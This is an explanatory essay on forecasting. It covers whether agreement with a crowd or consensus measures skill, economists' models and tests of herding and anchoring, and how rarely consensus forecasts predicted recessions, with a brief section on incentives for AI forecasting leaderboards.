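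Forecasters could also agree without doing any research. Suppose three people share a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all research it, or all submit zero, and in either case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Agreement on zero breaks down if the others know that at least one member always does the research.

Their main experiment, in June 2021, tested whether paying for agreement makes people less accurate. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups and asked them to forecast the values of ten quantities on June 30, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for bonuses based on outcomes. Another competed for bonuses based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, whose answers they couldn't see. In the control group, bonuses went to people drawn at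 random. They standardized each person's squared error so that the control group's average was 0 and lower scores were better.

| Group | Median error score |
|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy against outcomes | −0.53 |
| Paid for closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Control | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

The group paid for closeness to the panel and the group paid for accuracy against outcomes were almost equally accurate, and both beat the control group. When the full range of each forecast was scored instead of only its midpoint, the group paid for closeness did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). The panel was an unusually good target because its 17 members had excellent records and were themselves competing for accuracy against outcomes. The experiment shows that people rewarded for matching a good panel whose forecasts they can't see work about as hard and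 as well as people rewarded for matching outcomes. It tested incentives, not whether the participants closest to the panel were the most accurate.

A second study applied the method to questions whose answers can't be verified. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. For the first four days, members worked without access to message boards or crowd forecasts, and the teams never communicated with each other. The two teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

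The median forecast of total deaths for 2020, from both teams combined, was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams had drawn on the same kinds of published models and news stories, so keeping them apart could not make their errors independent. They may still have been right where they agreed about the policies, since a forecaster can underestimate an epidemic and correctly rank the measures against it. But treating their agreement as evidence that the death forecasts were right would have been a mistake.

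Seven of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

### What goes wrong when a condition fails

Without independence, the formula for agreement between a judge and the crowd gains an extra term:

pb + (1 − p)(1 − b) + 2 × covariance

Here b is the crowd's accuracy, and the covariance measures how much the judge tends to be right and wrong on the same questions as the crowd. The table applies this to a crowd that is right on 80% of questions.

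| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 74% |
| Independent | 70% | 62% |
| Makes all the crowd's mistakes and some others | 70% | 90% |
| Copies the crowd | 80% | 100% |

Ranking by agreement puts the two independent judges in the correct order, but it places the copier above both, even though the copier has no knowledge of its own. Copying also makes the majority less accurate. If 13 of the 25 judges in the earlier example repeat the first judge's answer, the majority always matches that judge and is right 60% of the time instead of 85%.

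The judge who makes all the crowd's mistakes is right 70% of the time, but agrees with the crowd much more often than the independent judge who is right 90% of the time. This judge doesn't need to see the crowd's answers, because relying on the same news and theories is enough to produce the same mistakes, in people and language models alike. Hiding the consensus from a forecaster therefore prevents copying but not shared errors.

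If the crowd is usually wrong, ranking judges by how often they agree with it puts the less accurate ones first, even when the judges are independent. When the crowd is right on only 40% of questions, a judge with 90% accuracy agrees with it 42% of the time, and a judge with 70% accuracy agrees 46% of the time. A crowd that does well overall can still be usually wrong on one topic, just as economists' forecasts can be good in ordinary years and miss recessions.

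When forecasts are probabilities, even a fairly small bias in the crowd can make agreement a misleading measure of skill. If the crowd overestimates the probability of a certain kind of event by 10 percentage points on average, scoring forecasters by their agreement with it favors those who make the same overestimate.

### How accurate are crowds?

In October 2026 a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published the largest test so far, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An earlier version was titled *The knowability of the future*. The team checked the calibration of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and 12 subjects. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

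*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), by the economist Alex Tabarrok, describes the markets' forecasts as accurate overall. They were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on a study of the forecasts. Accuracy improved as the event approached, mainly because participants became better at telling which events would happen.

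The team also found that crowds consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those of events involving elections. Under consensus scoring, a forecaster who corrected for these biases would lose points in the areas where the correction was most useful.

Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on surprising election results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. Such cases are weak evidence about calibration, much weaker than the million forecasts, because journalists choose them for being surprising, and even a well-calibrated market should be wrong on one in ten of the events to which it gives a 90% chance.

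However, proxy scoring needs an unbiased proxy, which is a stronger requirement than good calibration. Suppose half of a set of events have a true chance of 90% and the other half 10%, and the crowd gives every one of them 50%. The crowd is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events happen. But it is useless for finding skill, because a forecaster who knows each true chance has a squared distance of 0.16 from the crowd on every question, while one who knows nothing and always answers 50% has a distance of 0. An unbiased proxy would average 90% on the first half and 10% on the second.

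A crowd must therefore also be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Real crowds do this much better than the crowd in the example, but they are worst at it soon after a question opens.

Crowds of proven forecasters can share a bias too. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public. But both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

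The clearest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would get a gold-medal result by the 2025 contest, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. At that contest, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had said 40%. The table shows the squared error of that forecast and of the experts' forecast, first against the superforecasters' number and then against the outcome. Lower errors are better.

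| Forecast | Against the superforecasters' 2.3% | Against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.142 | 0.360 |
| 8.6% (domain experts) | 0.004 | 0.835 |

For three years, consensus scoring would have rated the experts as almost perfect and the other forecaster as poor. A single event can't prove that a 2.3% forecast was unreasonable, since events with that probability happen about once in 43 cases. But the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress more generally, which makes a shared bias more likely than bad luck.

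Crowds on the four platforms overestimated the chances of technology events, the opposite of the bias Gilead's team found. The two results cover different people, questions and time horizons, and AI progress is only one part of technology. Still, they mean that an evaluator can't apply one standard correction to every consensus on technology questions, and would need to know how the particular crowd did on similar questions that have resolved.

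## Why would a professional forecaster shade a forecast toward the consensus?

Unlike participants in the Good Judgment Project, people who forecast for a living often have a reason to stay close to the consensus. Clients, employers and the press compare their forecasts, and a forecaster who is wrong alone looks worse than one who is wrong along with everyone else. Economists use the term "herding" for moving a published forecast away from one's own best estimate and toward the consensus. Other rewards, such as publicity for the year's most accurate forecaster, encourage forecasters to move away from the consensus.

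### When closeness pays

Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared error of the published forecast plus k times its squared distance from the consensus. If the forecaster's best estimate is e and the consensus is c, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is

f = (e + k × c) / (1 + k)

The best forecast to publish is a weighted average of the private estimate and the consensus, as in the reciprocal-scoring model, where k is the weight on the consensus relative to the private estimate. If a forecaster expects growth of 3% and the consensus is 2%, the best number to publish is 2.75% when k is 1/3 and 2.5% when k is 1. If the forecaster benefits from standing out, k is negative, which leads to anti-herding. When k is −0.2, the forecaster publishes 3.25%.

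Shading a forecast slightly barely reduces its accuracy. If the consensus is 2% and a forecaster's best estimate is 3%, with a typical error of 1 percentage point, publishing 2.75% raises that error only to 1.03 points and cuts the distance from the consensus by a quarter. Even a weak reward for closeness to the consensus should therefore lead to some shading.

A reader who knew k could work backward from the published number to the private estimate. In practice, readers see only the published number.

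### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained why people might benefit from staying close to the consensus. Their model is about managers who choose whether to invest, but it applies to anyone whose reputation depends on their judgment. Moreno de Barreda (2011) works through a simple version in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*.

Managers A and B are each either able or not, and neither they nor their evaluators know which. Each has private evidence about whether an investment will succeed. Able managers see the same evidence, which is usually right, while the others see random noise. A decides first, B decides after seeing A's decision, and the evaluators judge both once the result is known.

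Suppose half of all managers are able, able managers' evidence is right 80% of the time, and success and failure are equally likely at the start. The table shows the probability that evaluators assign to B being able if they assume B acted on private evidence.

| B's decision | B turns out right | B turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 65% | 46% |
| Opposite to A's | 53% | 13% |

Manager B decides after manager A, and B's reputation, the estimated probability that B is able, starts at 50%. If both make the same wrong decision, B's reputation barely falls, but being wrong alone ruins it. Being right alone also earns B a lower reputation than being right with A, because two able managers would never disagree. When B's evidence contradicts A's, B considers success and failure equally likely. B's expected reputation is then 56% after agreeing with A and 33% after disagreeing, so B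 copies A.

Evaluators who understand this learn nothing about B from the decision. Nobody learns what B's evidence was either.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able people to have correlated evidence. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on their paper, showed that this is true only in a special case. Suppose everyone starts out thinking success slightly more likely than failure, and A invests. If B's evidence is unfavorable, it only cancels A's favorable evidence, and B still thinks success slightly more likely. B therefore looks more able by seeming to have had favorable evidence, and so invests. B may do this even when the odds are too poor to justify the investment.

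### Reputation and contests

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, asked what forecasters would publish if they all reported at the same time and so had no earlier forecast to copy. They compared a setting where forecasters want a reputation for good private information with one where they compete for a prize for the closest forecast.

Suppose the consensus forecast for growth, based on public information, is 2%. A forecaster also has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 4% and is as reliable as the public information. The best estimate is then 3%, and an honest forecaster publishes it.

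If the audience assumes the forecast is honest, it can work out from the 3% forecast that the private evidence pointed to 4%. When the growth figure arrives, the audience will judge that evidence by how close it was to the figure. The forecaster expects growth of 3%, so would rather seem to have had evidence pointing to 3%. An honest forecaster with such evidence would publish 2.5%, so the strategic forecaster publishes 2.5%, which reduces the weight on the private evidence from a half to a quarter.

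This works only if the audience is naive. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that when the audience understands the incentive, no equilibrium conveys all the forecaster's private information. In the simplest equilibrium, the forecaster can credibly communicate only whether the evidence was above or below the public expectation. If the public and private information each have a typical error of 1 point, every forecast is about 2.6% or 1.4%, and evidence pointing to 2.1% leads to the same forecast as evidence pointing to 4%. The forecasts are no longer shaded toward the consensus, but they are much less informative.

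The result depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate their differences from the consensus, because better-informed forecasters stray further from public expectations.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. The standard theory predicts this, since forecasters have less reason to shade toward a public expectation that is uncertain. The experiment also produced behavior that the theory does not predict.

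In the contest, forecasters who tie for first place share the prize. Publishing a forecast slightly above the honest 3% barely reduces the chance of being right, because the forecaster's probability curve peaks at 3%. But it noticeably reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize, since their forecasts cluster around 2%. In equilibrium, the forecaster puts a weight of 0.62 on the private evidence and publishes about 3.2%.

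The distortion is proportionally larger for forecasters who know less. A forecaster whose private evidence is a tenth as precise as the public information should give that evidence a weight of 9%, but in the contest gives it 27%.

Real forecasters face both incentives. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) combined the two models in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* and found that forecasters report honestly only if the incentives cancel exactly. They fitted the combined model to *Business Week*'s growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004 and estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that would have been best for accuracy. The contest incentive therefore seems to have been stronger, although overconfident forecasters would produce the same pattern.

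### Forecasting for publicity

If a consensus is hard to beat, it is puzzling that forecasters publish anything else. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) found that the consensus growth forecast in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* was more accurate than the forecasts of all but one of 38 firms from 1977 to 1995. Four firms beat the consensus in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none beat it in both.

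Their explanation was publicity. *Business Week* published a profile and photograph of the economist who had made the best forecast the year before, and the publisher of *Blue Chip* held an annual dinner for its winner. The press had little reason to name the worst forecasters, since a survey needs firms willing to take part.

In one model, a forecaster's pay depends on accuracy and on a publicity bonus split among everyone who predicted the exact outcome. Suppose 50 forecasters all agree that growth has a 20% chance of being 1%, a 60% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 3%. If pay depends only on accuracy, all 50 publish 2%. If it depends only on publicity, 30 publish 2%, ten publish 1% and ten publish 3%. Nobody gains by switching, because a 60% chance of a thirtieth of the bonus has the same expected value as a 20% chance of a tenth.

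The published forecasts make the forecasters appear to disagree widely, although they all hold the same view. The forecasts still average 2%, so the consensus can remain accurate even when many of the individual forecasts are deliberately wrong.

The model also predicts that forecasters who gain most from publicity will stray furthest from the consensus. In the *Blue Chip* data, independent forecasters tended to be furthest from it, while those at banks and industrial corporations, which need accurate numbers for their own planning, tended to be closest. Laster and colleagues called this evidence necessarily indirect, since firms also differ in their methods and information.

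### Career stage

Lamont, who worked for a forecasting firm for two years, said of forecasters in *The University of Chicago Magazine*, "What they get paid for is their reputation." Reputation should matter most to forecasters who have not yet established one. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) used two decades of *Business Week* forecasts and found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established.

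The pattern fits a model in which young forecasters play it safe, but it doesn't show that they were suppressing better estimates. The radical forecasts were less accurate, so staying near the consensus may simply have been good forecasting.

The economist Tom Stark repeated Lamont's analysis on the Survey of Professional Forecasters in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997). His results contradicted Lamont's, and he argued that a difference in method between this survey and the one Lamont used could explain both results.

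The Survey of Professional Forecasters does not reveal who made which forecast, which should remove much of the incentive to distort. But according to industry experts cited by Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters often send it the numbers they have already prepared for publication, so even an anonymous survey is not a reliable record of what they believe.

More recently, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compared stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. The results were broadly consistent with the idea that a high reputation makes experts less likely to herd, because it protects them if they are wrong.

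### Herding, Bayesian updating and anchoring

A forecaster can be close to the consensus for reasons that aren't strategic. In Bayesian updating, forecasters treat other people's forecasts as evidence and revise their own estimates accordingly. In anchoring, they stay too close to a number they have seen, for whatever reason. Unlike herders, forecasters who update or anchor publish what they believe.

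All three can lead to the same published number. In the table, the consensus is 2%, each forecaster's own evidence points to 4%, and each publishes 2.5%.

| Forecaster | Weight the evidence deserves | What the forecaster believes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updater, whose evidence is less reliable than the consensus | 1/4 | 2.5%, correctly |
| Herder, whose evidence is as reliable as the consensus | 1/2 | 3%, but publishes 2.5% |
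| Anchored forecaster, whose evidence is as reliable as the consensus | 1/2 | 2.5%, but should believe 3% |

An observer who doesn't know how reliable each forecaster's evidence was can't distinguish the three by their published numbers alone. Outcomes over many such forecasts would help, because growth would average 2.5% for the Bayesian updater and 3% for the other two, whose errors would therefore be predictable. Statistical tests for herding build on this idea.

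An evaluator can't distinguish herding from anchoring by outcomes alone, because both forecasters publish the same number and make the same errors. The evaluator would have to change the conditions under which they forecast. Rewarding accuracy against outcomes should stop the herder but not the anchored forecaster. Hiding the consensus would stop both, but it would also take useful information away from the Bayesian updater.

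Similar forecasts are also weak evidence of herding. When private evidence is poor, honest forecasters give it little weight, so their forecasts end up close together. Honest forecasts also vary less than the outcomes they predict. In the example with equally reliable public and private information, their variance is half that of growth, so commentators who take cautious forecasts as a sign of herding may be wrong.

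Legitimate updating can still make the consensus less informative. Suppose people decide one after another whether to invest, and the first two invest because their evidence is favorable. A third person with equally reliable but unfavorable evidence is right to follow them, since two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person then learns nothing from the third's decision and follows for the same reason. A hundred matching decisions may therefore reflect only the first two people's evidence, even though everyone behaved sensibly. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this statistical herding in their comment.

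The reason for a bold forecast is just as hard to identify. A forecaster may exaggerate to win a contest, be overconfident, or react too strongly to news. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters typically over-react to news, which can happen without any strategic motive.

### How the reward changes the forecast

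The models give different results for the same forecaster. Here the consensus is again 2%, the forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and the best estimate is 3%.

| What earns the reward | Published forecast |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the consensus only | 2.0% |
| Accuracy and closeness, equally weighted | 2.5% |
| A reputation for good evidence, with a trusting audience | 2.5% |
| Low squared error against the outcome | 3.0% |
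| Being the closest of many forecasters | 3.2% |

Forecasters do best by reporting honestly only when they are scored against the outcome and their reward depends on the size of the error. Ottaviani and Sørensen concluded that forecasters concerned with their reputation also have no reason to shade if their audience commits in advance to judging them by the size of their errors. The Brier score likewise rewards honest reporting of probabilities.

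A language model has no career to protect, but its developers choose its prompts, its training target and which versions enter a competition, and the reward affects all of these choices. When Metaculus searched for prompts that scored well against its community prediction, it was rewarding closeness to that prediction.

### Leaderboards with many entries

A leaderboard that uses a proper scoring rule can still work like a winner-takes-all contest. If only the top place brings attention, developers care more about their chance of coming first than about their average score. Entering several versions of a system improves that chance. The following example extends the contest model to leaderboards by reasoning alone and isn't based on data about what AI developers do.

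Suppose a model correctly forecasts a 70% chance of yes on each of several independent questions. Its developer enters the model unchanged in a contest, along with one copy that forecasts 80% on every question and another that forecasts 60%. The unchanged version has the best expected Brier score, but over ten questions one of the altered copies beats it 73% of the time. Over 100 questions this still happens about 23% of the time.

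Anyone who looks only at the team's best entry will mistake this luck for skill. The problem is worse when several questions depend on the same event, such as one election, because they give less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

Copying the consensus is unlikely to put a forecaster first, since everyone who submits the same market price gets the same score, but it does help a forecaster avoid coming last. Developers of weak systems therefore have a reason to stay close to the consensus, while developers of systems near the top have a reason to move away from it.

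Limiting each team to one entry, chosen before any question resolves, removes the advantage of submitting many versions, but it doesn't make honesty the best strategy. If ten independent questions each have a 70% chance of resolving yes and every rival forecasts 70%, a team that forecasts 80% wins outright 38% of the time, while a team that also forecasts 70% can only tie.

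## Do economists herd, and how often does their consensus fail?

Some researchers find that economists herd, more find anti-herding, and a comparison of the methods suggests that ordinary error can produce either result in several tests. The evidence is clearer that the consensus does well in ordinary years but usually misses recessions. In a study of 63 countries, the average private forecast made in April of the year before a recession predicted only five of 153 recessions. Forecasters can miss a recession together without copying one another, because they mostly have the same data and similar methods.

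### A test for herding

A forecaster who herds makes predictable errors. If the consensus for growth is 2% and the forecaster's best estimate is 3%, publishing 2.5% leaves the forecast too low more often than too high. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, turned this pattern into a test for stock analysts, who forecast company earnings. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, applied it to growth forecasts as follows:

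1. Compare each forecast with the latest consensus the forecaster could have seen, leaving out that forecaster's own contribution.
2. Among the forecasts above the consensus, find the share that overshoot the outcome.
3. Among the forecasts below the consensus, find the share that undershoot it.
4. Average the two shares. The result is the statistic S.

Honest forecasts should be too high as often as too low, regardless of the consensus, so S should be one half. Herding pulls forecasts toward the consensus, so those above it overshoot the outcome less often and those below it undershoot less often, which pushes S below one half. Anti-herding pushes S above one half.

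Suppose 40 forecasts are above the consensus and 16 of them overshoot, while 20 are below it and seven undershoot. The shares are 40% and 35%, and S is their average, 0.375. If nobody herds, the standard error of S is a quarter of √(1/40 + 1/20), or about 0.07. S is therefore 1.8 standard errors below one half, which suggests herding but falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Averaging the two shares protects the test against shocks that hit everyone. For example, suppose the consensus growth forecast is 2% for each of many countries. The forecaster's best estimate is 3% for half of them and 1% for the other half, with a typical error of 1 point. Herders move their forecasts half a point from their best estimate toward the consensus, and anti-herders move theirs 0.2 points away from it. The table shows the results in a normal year and in a global slump that unexpectedly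 lowers growth by 1 point everywhere.

| Forecasters | Year | High forecasts that overshoot | Low forecasts that undershoot | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Normal | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Honest | Slump | 84% | 16% | 0.50 |
| Herding | Normal | 31% | 31% | 0.31 |
| Herding | Slump | 69% | 7% | 0.38 |
| Anti-herding | Normal | 58% | 58% | 0.58 |
| Anti-herding | Slump | 88% | 21% | 0.55 |

In the slump, S, the average of the two shares, stays at exactly one half for honest forecasters, although their high forecasts alone would suggest that they were exaggerating. For the other forecasters, the slump moves S closer to one half, but S stays on the same side of it.

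The same property prevents the test from detecting a wrong consensus. A group of honest forecasters who all miss a recession still gets a perfect S of 0.50, because the test detects only forecasters who misplace themselves relative to the consensus.

### Analysts and economists who exaggerate

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd. Chen and Jiang reached a similar conclusion in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*. Using both a regression and a probability-based method, they found that analysts, on average, gave their private information too much weight.

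Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found the opposite in analysts' stock recommendations. A recommendation has no resolved outcome to compare it with, so they looked at how share prices reacted. Prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation was further from the consensus, which suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and pay more attention when one doesn't. Analysts at large brokerages were more likely to herd. Both findings can be true, since an analyst may be bold about next quarter's earnings, which the company will soon announce, but cautious about telling clients to sell.

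The largest of these studies on economists, by Rülke and colleagues, used 226,851 growth forecasts from 1,604 forecasters in 45 countries, which the firm Consensus Economics had collected each month and published with the forecasters' names. The 2012 working paper reported anti-herding in most industrial countries but herding in a set of emerging economies, and linked the herding to economic crises. The journal version, *Herding behavior of business cycle forecasters* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2016), reports anti-herding in general, with more of it in forecasts for the next year than for the current one. It also describes some evidence that forecasters exaggerated less when uncertainty was high, which is a weaker claim than that they herded.

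Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, applied the same test to US forecasts of annual growth and inflation. Forecasters tended to exaggerate their differences, except at the shortest horizon, where they tended to herd.

Some forecasters may also avoid agreeing with an official forecast. Rülke (2011), in *Do private sector forecasters desire to deviate from the German council*, compared more than 6,000 private forecasts with those of Germany's council of economic experts. The council was more accurate on growth, unemployment and public finances. Rülke concluded that private forecasters deliberately deviated from the council's forecasts and were less accurate as a result.

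### Following last month's average

In *Copycats and Common Swings*, Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002) studied how each forecaster's forecast changed from month to month instead of comparing it with the outcome. Consensus Economics asks for forecasts of a given year's growth every month for 24 months, starting in January of the year before, and each month the forecasters can see the previous month's average. Using the forecasts for 1993 to 1996, the researchers estimated how much each new forecast depended on the forecaster's own previous forecast, the group's previous average and the spread of the group's forecasts.

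In the UK, 19 of 31 firms moved significantly toward the group's average. Some moved far, including one that gave the average a weight of 0.57 and its own previous forecast 0.41. The five firms with the most persistent forecasts did not move toward the average. In Japan, two of the ten firms followed the average and gave no significant weight to their own previous forecasts.

Gallo and colleagues also described imitation among the 17 US firms as quite strong, but they estimated a weight of only 0.04 on the group's average forecast, compared with 0.85 on the firm's own previous forecast. If the group's average had been one point higher, a typical US firm's next forecast would have been 0.04 points higher. The effect is statistically significant and could build up over 24 months, but it is tiny in any one month.

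They drew two lessons for people who use these surveys. One is that buying forecasts from many firms adds little if the forecasts move together, because averaging can't remove an error they all share. The other is that a narrow spread of forecasts doesn't measure how certain the outcome is. In the final month of forecasting US growth for 1995, every forecast was between 2.6% and 3.4%, and the first official figure was 2.1%. Part of that gap probably came from the US government's switch in January 1996 to a new method of calculating real growth, which lowered the published rate.

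However, a forecaster who moves toward last month's average may be learning from it rather than herding, and Gallo and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to tell imitation from a response to new information.

### Why the tests disagree

*Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) listed 20 earlier studies of economic and business forecasters. By its classification, seven found herding, ten found anti-herding, two found both and one found neither. Of the seven studies published before 2009, six reported herding, while all eight published from 2009 to 2013 reported anti-herding. The studies cover different countries and variables, but economists are unlikely to have changed their habits so completely. More plausibly, researchers changed their methods, as many adopted the test from *Who herds?*.

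Clements showed how ordinary error can look like herding on one test and anti-herding on another. Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2%, which is also the best forecast anyone could make. One forecaster, who pays no attention to anyone else's number, reads too much into a strong month of car sales and publishes 2.5%. Three months later the mistake has usually gone, and the forecaster moves back toward 2%. A test based on revisions counts this as herding. But because growth averages 2%, the 2.5% forecast is too high about 69% of the time if the typical error is 1 point, and a test based on overshooting counts this as anti-herding.

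Clements called any difference between forecasters "noise" if it doesn't come from useful private evidence. Forecasters produce noise when they hold different views of long-run growth, use different models, give evidence the wrong weight, or worry more about errors in one direction than the other.

He then ran three tests on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using about 150 people who had each made at least ten forecasts at a given horizon. The table shows the share of people for whom each test found a significant effect, with ranges across horizons.

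| Test | Inflation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions move toward the earlier consensus, a sign of herding | 57–67% | 34–59% |
| Forecasts overshoot on the side away from the earlier consensus, a sign of anti-herding | 58–66% | 30–58% |
| Adapted from Gallo and colleagues, and unaffected by noise | 17–18% | 13–20% |

At face value, the top two rows would mean that about half of the forecasters herd and about half anti-herd. Noise is a better explanation than strategy because it triggers the tests in those rows but not the one in the bottom row. Chance alone would produce a significant result for about 5% of people, so the bottom row is consistent with the consensus influencing a minority in some way. But only 1% to 8% met the stricter definition of herding that Gallo and colleagues used.

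The result also depends on what the researcher assumes forecasters knew. When Clements compared each person's forecast with the consensus from the same survey round, which no forecaster had seen when submitting, the share of forecasters who appeared to herd in the revisions test rose to 74–79% for inflation. He concluded that the evidence for herding or anti-herding in this survey was "far from compelling."

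These findings come from an anonymous survey, and firms that publish under their own names may behave differently. The findings also weaken the case against the German private forecasters, because noise alone would scatter their forecasts around the council's and make them less accurate.

### Anchoring on last month's data

Forecasters can all make the same mistake without seeing each other's forecasts if they all stay too close to the same published number. In *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, Campbell and Sharpe (2009) used average forecasts from surveys by the firm Money Market Services to test whether forecasts of monthly US statistics, such as retail sales and consumer confidence, stayed too close to the previous months' figures.

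Their model treats the consensus as a weighted average of the best available prediction and an anchor, which is either last month's figure or the average of the last three months:

consensus = λ × best prediction + (1 − λ) × anchor

If λ is less than 1, the consensus is anchored, and its errors are predictable. Suppose the consumer confidence index was 100 last month and the best prediction for this month is 110. If λ is 0.6, the consensus is 106, and the actual figure will be 4 points higher on average. Anyone who saw that the consensus was above last month's figure could predict that it was too low.

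In the 2007 version of the paper, Campbell and Sharpe found significant anchoring in eight of ten series, using data from the early 1990s to March 2006. The anchor's weight was about 40% for consumer confidence and about 20% for retail sales. For retail sales, the gap between the consensus and the anchor explained a quarter of the variation in forecast errors. One of the two exceptions was inflation excluding food and energy, for which the consensus was 0.2% in 117 of 176 months, leaving little variation to test.

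They then checked whether bond traders noticed the bias. They measured the change in US Treasury yields from five minutes before each release to ten minutes after it, and split each forecast error into the part that anchoring made predictable and the rest. Yields responded strongly to the rest but not to the predictable part. Traders therefore seem to have corrected for the bias and had better forecasts than the published consensus.

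Campbell and Sharpe couldn't tell whether forecasters anchored because of how they thought or because of how employers and clients rewarded them. Anchoring may not be universal. *Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a study of forecasts of the PMI (a monthly index of business conditions), reports anti-herding and "anti-anchoring," in which forecasters stray too far from the anchor. Both made the forecasts less accurate.

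### How few recessions the consensus predicted

Growth usually changes little from one year to the next, so a cautious consensus forecast is accurate most of the time. In December 2025, Gascon (2025) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis judged that professional forecasts for that year had so far been rather accurate. Recessions are harder to forecast because the forecast has to depart from the recent past.

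An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared the monthly average forecasts from Consensus Economics with those in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. A forecast missed a recession if it predicted positive growth. The table shows how many recessions each source missed and its average overestimate of growth, in percentage points, across those recession years.

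| Date of the forecast | Missed by private consensus | Missed by IMF | Overestimate, private consensus | Overestimate, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 4.82 | 5.15 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 72 | 2.01 | 1.94 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

In the April before a recession, both sources typically expected growth of about 3%. The private consensus forecast for US growth in 2009 fell from about 3% in January 2008 to close to −3% in December 2009.

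False alarms were much rarer than misses. In forecasts made in April of the preceding year, the private consensus wrongly predicted a recession for eight of the 1,153 country-years in which output didn't fall, and the IMF did so for 14. The private consensus predicted only 13 recessions at that horizon, and five of them happened.

BNN Bloomberg (2019) quoted the economist Andrew Brigden as writing that since 1988 the IMF had "never forecast a developed economy recession" more than a few months ahead. The IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they happened. An and colleagues found a better record for the same point in the year, when the IMF predicted slightly more than half of the recessions in their sample.

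### Private and official forecasts make the same mistakes

The IMF and the private forecasters missed nearly the same number of recessions by nearly the same amount. An and colleagues also found correlations above 0.9 between the two groups' errors across all years, including years without a recession.

In forecasts made in October for the following year, the private consensus was more accurate than the IMF for 47 of the 63 countries, though the difference was statistically significant for only 14. The IMF was more accurate for the other 16, significantly so for three. For advanced economies, the IMF's April forecasts were more often better than the consensus.

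The errors of the private consensus and the IMF are so closely related that an evaluator who graded a model against the consensus would get little independent confirmation from grading it against the IMF as well.

### Were the recessions predictable?

The count of five in 153 may make forecasters look worse than they were. When a recession has a one-in-eight chance of happening, the best single forecast is usually positive growth, even though that forecast will be wrong if the recession occurs. Researchers also choose the recession years after the fact, so even a forecaster who used the available evidence perfectly would appear too optimistic in those years and too pessimistic in booms. A fairer test is whether forecasters failed to use evidence they had.

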